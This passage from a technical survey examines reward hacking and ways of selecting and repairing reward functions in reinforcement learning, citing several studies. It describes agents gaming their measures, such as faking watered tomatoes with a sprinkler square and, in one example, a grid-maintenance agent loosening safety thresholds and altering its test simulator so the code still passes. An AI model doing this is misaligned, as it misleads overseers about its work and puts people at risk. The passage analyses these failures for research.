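An omission can matter much more when the policy makes public decisions. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) simulate an epidemic in which an agent tightens or relaxes a lockdown. The faulty reward leaves out the political damage from restrictions, and an agent trained on it keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected. Researchers who selected reward functions by a measure with the same omission would have no reason to prefer a more lenient policy.

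### Passing the check without doing the task

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a small grid world where an agent's task is to water tomatoes. If the agent visits a sprinkler square, all the tomatoes look watered, whether or not they are. An agent trained on how the tomatoes look never waters them all.

Suppose a pool contains one policy that goes to the sprinkler and another that actually waters 90% of the tomatoes. If success is measured by how many tomatoes look watered, the sprinkler policy scores 100% and is selected, even though it does hardly any of the task. When a measure only omits part of the task, the selected policy may still do most of what people want.

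Larger pools make this more likely. If 3% of candidates train a policy that fakes success perfectly, the chance that a pool contains at least one such candidate is about 11% for a pool of 4, 39% for 16 and 91% for 80. As in the five-output calculation, a rare error that receives a top score becomes more harmful as the number of draws grows.

Success rates alone can't show whether any of the hands trained on the kettle task held the kettle beside the bucket without pouring. The simulator represents the water as many small balls, so a better check would count the balls in the bucket. The same list of tasks has a simpler error in all four door tasks, where the name and the description contradict each other. The description of DoorOpenInward, for example, asks for an open door to be closed. Because the language model reads the description but selection follows the formula, every candidate may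 train a policy to do the opposite of what the score counts if the description and formula disagree.

### Can designers patch every fault?

All of these faults are easy to correct once someone notices them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that correcting faults one at a time will not be enough for a very capable agent. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Sparse objectives are usually consequentialist.

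In one example, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This improves its score but raises the risk of a serious blackout.

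In the formal version, the designer's true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent maximises the expected value of a proxy, $\hat r$, which the designer fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference levels:

- $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still is an example. It is useless but does little harm.
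- $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be near zero and far below $V_0$, because such an agent would skilfully rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these levels. Their main theorem states that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

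$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the lower reference level. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different two coins are that land heads with the two given probabilities. A capable agent that aims for a given outcome reaches it with some probability, averaged over the possible environments, and $p$ is the highest such probability across all outcomes.

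$D$ is divided by $p$ because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the proxy has to identify roughly $1/p$ acceptable alternatives. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer must then supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

That is a lot to write by hand, but it is feasible. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent because they assume that specifying one outcome could take terabytes. In the theorem, however, $D$ grows only with the logarithm of how rare acceptable outcomes are. Making $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits, so $D$ reaches terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They could be that rare among complete records of everything the agent will observe, but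 that is an assumption of the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that $p$ would stay just as small for groups. This follows if all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, but not if they vary independently. In a group of a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, at least one is attainable 63% of the time, so the factor $1/p$ falls from a million to about 1.6.

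The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and finds the exact best policy for the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for weaker optimisation. If an agent stays close enough to a harmless default policy, even a proxy with very little information can improve on $V_0$, provided some of the default policies are better than others. They leave open what happens with systems whose training has ended, such as the policies in a candidate pool.

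Selecting among a few candidates is weak optimisation, because keeping one of $n$ independent drafts can make any type of policy at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draft. If one draft in 10,000 leads to a disastrous policy, a search with 80 independent drafts returns one at most 0.8% of the time. This limit doesn't protect against common faults. Training is also a far stronger optimiser than selection, and when the training reward includes the sparse reward, as it often does, the agent learns to exploit the sparse reward's flaws directly.

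### When success is undefined

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a search that treated an undefined success measure as zero. The researchers extended their method from grid worlds to two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Neither task has a yes-or-no test of success, so the success flag in the code was always false.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* used the detector described earlier, which warns of reward hacking when return is high and success is low. On the running tasks, the return was around 2,000 and the recorded success rate was always zero, so the detector warned of reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful shaping terms.

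The evidence that the warnings misled the language model comes from its revisions. The final scores don't show how much damage this did. On HalfCheetah, policies averaged 2,040 after these revisions and 2,190 with a single unrevised reward, only about 0.6 standard errors apart. On Hopper, the revised rewards did slightly better, 525 against 485.

The researchers then switched off the success-based warnings for these tasks. The new version compared the return in the two halves of each probe run and issued a warning if it fell by more than 10% or changed by less than 5%. This ended the false warnings about reward hacking, but the scores were still no clear improvement on a single attempt (2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper, with six runs each). A return trend also can't replace a success measure, because if the return includes the generated reward, an agent getting better at exploiting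 that reward will show a healthy upward trend.

Selecting by the same flag would have failed differently, because every candidate would have tied at zero. The researchers compared the final policies by episode return, so a usable measure existed. The code should have recorded success as undefined, and the search should have stopped until someone supplied another measure.

The detector may also give false alarms when success is well defined. Without it, average success was higher on KeyCorridor and no lower on the other three tasks in the same test. The researchers kept it partly because they considered it a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, but average success rose there too when it was removed, from 21% to 25%.

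Another of their experiments suggests that false alarms were not the problem on KeyCorridor. If they were, raising the return threshold should have helped by making warnings rarer. But when the researchers raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, average success fell from 74% to 48%. Neither experiment is conclusive, because each setting had at most five runs and the standard deviations were 40 points or more.

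### Letting a language model write the measure

If nobody has written a success measure, a language model can try to write one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system that does this. The user describes the robot and its task in ordinary language. One language model writes eight reward candidates per round, and the system trains a policy on each and records how the policy behaves.

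To judge the policies, a language model first reasons about what good behaviour looks like and proposes a way to measure it. It then writes one program that computes the measure from the recordings and another that ranks the candidates. The system repeats this process to create three independent judges and selects the candidate with the most votes. The judges stay the same in later rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt on five simulated tasks, with ten full searches per task, and also ran a version that selected by measures they wrote themselves. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ten searches' results on four of the tasks. They trained each policy with the same random seed as in the search. Eureka also used the human-written measures.

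| Task and human-written measure | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt, model-written measures | LEARN-Opt, human-written measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.54 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.28 ± 2.23 | 6.27 ± 2.40 | 8.12 ± 0.42 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.14 ± 1.26 | 4.93 ± 0.67 | 5.33 ± 0.32 |
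| Cabinet, share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.36 | 0.38 ± 0.37 |

The last two columns come from the same system, so they are the best guide to how much the model-written measures hurt performance. Human-written measures gave better averages on all four tasks and much more consistent results for the quadcopter and the four-legged ant. The difference between the ant averages is about 2.4 standard errors. On the fifth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the model-written measures did slightly better when new policies were trained with other seeds. The comparison with Eureka is weaker evidence about selection. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure on the cabinet to missing information in its prompt.

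Cardenoso and Caarls emphasise the best result from ten searches, where LEARN-Opt matched or beat Eureka on most tasks. But they identified that result with their own measures. Someone without such a measure would have ten winning rewards and no established way to choose among them. The average winner was usually no better than the original reward. They also used the human measures to decide how many judges to use, by having the judges choose from 150 recorded pools and counting how often the choice matched the one made with the human measure. Agreement improved as they added judges, up to three, and fell when each judge used more measures.

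Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. LEARN-Opt's judges all read the same task description. For the humanoid, speed is again the only goal in that description, so the judges would probably have missed the problem that the 20 students noticed.

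According to Su and colleagues, CARD also uses a language model's judgement. In its trajectory preference evaluation, the language model decides whether the recorded behaviour matches the objective, which avoids training a new policy at every revision. However, the language model is also given the last policy's task score, so the benchmark's measure still supplies part of the ground truth. CARD's results in the comparison described earlier therefore don't show how well its preference test would work alone.

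When a language model both writes the reward and evaluates the behaviour, the same misinterpretation of the task may affect both. A human-written check on even a small sample of runs could reveal the error.

### Adding limits and asking people

A simple remedy for a known omission is to add a limit. Researchers can keep the candidate with the highest task score among those that stay within set bounds:

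$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \hat J(\pi_p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat C_k(\pi_p) \le c_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Each $\hat C_k$ is the measured amount of an unwanted effect, such as energy used or objects damaged, and $c_k$ is the most that people will accept. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the unwanted effect that training did not account for was invalid deliveries. A limit at the baseline's 0.80 per episode would have rejected the first-generation winner, which made 1.25, and accepted the second-generation winner, which made 0.30.

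With limits, nobody has to decide how many soups an invalid delivery is worth, as they would with a weighted sum. But the values checked against the limits are also estimates, and a candidate that has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only 59% of the time. If people can't agree on limits either, researchers can drop every candidate that another one beats on all measures and let a person choose among the rest.

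Human judgement can also replace the score entirely. In REvolve, Hazra and colleagues (2024) run an evolutionary search over reward functions and use people's choices between videos of the trained agents to decide which functions survive. They tested it on simulated driving, humanoid movement and a robot hand, where good behaviour is hard to express as a formula, and reported better results than earlier methods. Because the viewers' choices serve as the ground truth, the search can select for qualities that nobody has written down, but it can also select for behaviour that only looks good on video.

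The main drawback of human review is the attention it requires. Comparing every pair in a pool of 16 takes 120 comparisons, while reviewing only the two best by task score takes one. When a task has a rough success measure, it makes sense to shortlist candidates by that measure and have people watch the finalists. A reviewer would immediately notice a kettle that never tips, but video doesn't show overheating motors or a treatment's price. A reviewer who saw the tomatoes only through the agent's sensors would also be fooled.

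### Repairing a faulty reward from preferences

Reviewers' choices can do more than reject a winner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use them to correct the faulty reward itself, with a method called preference-based reward repair. It keeps the human-written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. The method then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and asks which run in each pair is better.

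The correction has to make the total rewards fit the answers. The method assumes that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the runs' total rewards. Suppose the faulty reward gives 10 to a run that circles and 2 to a run that finishes the task, and the person prefers the second. The formula gives this answer a probability of only about 0.03%. Raising the second run's reward to 11 or lowering the first run's to 1 would both bring it to 73%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add penalties that favour lowering the reward of the rejected run, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too generous. Another penalty discourages changes where the faulty reward already agrees with the person. Both penalties fade over time in case these assumptions are wrong.

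The experiments tested the repair method on the epidemic, tomato, insulin dosing and motorway traffic tasks, with three seeds each. Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy on all four. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone and correcting the faulty reward without the special penalties. After the first round of preferences, none of them outperformed the repair method on any task. On every task except traffic, the repair method beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. On traffic, learning from preferences alone did about as well.

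Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences in these experiments from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of collecting them from people. This is common practice because expert answers are expensive. The results therefore show that the method can recover a known objective from comparisons, but not that people could make the comparisons reliably. For each comparison in the insulin task, a person would have to judge two runs of 5,760 steps each. The theoretical guarantee is that the policy will be at least as good as the reference policy once further repairs stop changing it, but this holds only under demanding assumptions, including error-free preferences.

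Researchers could use a repaired reward as the selection score in a search loop. It would then only have to rank a few finished policies correctly, which is easier than staying reliable while a policy is trained to maximize it. Longer training on a repaired reward is still risky. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it, results held up or improved on the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task.
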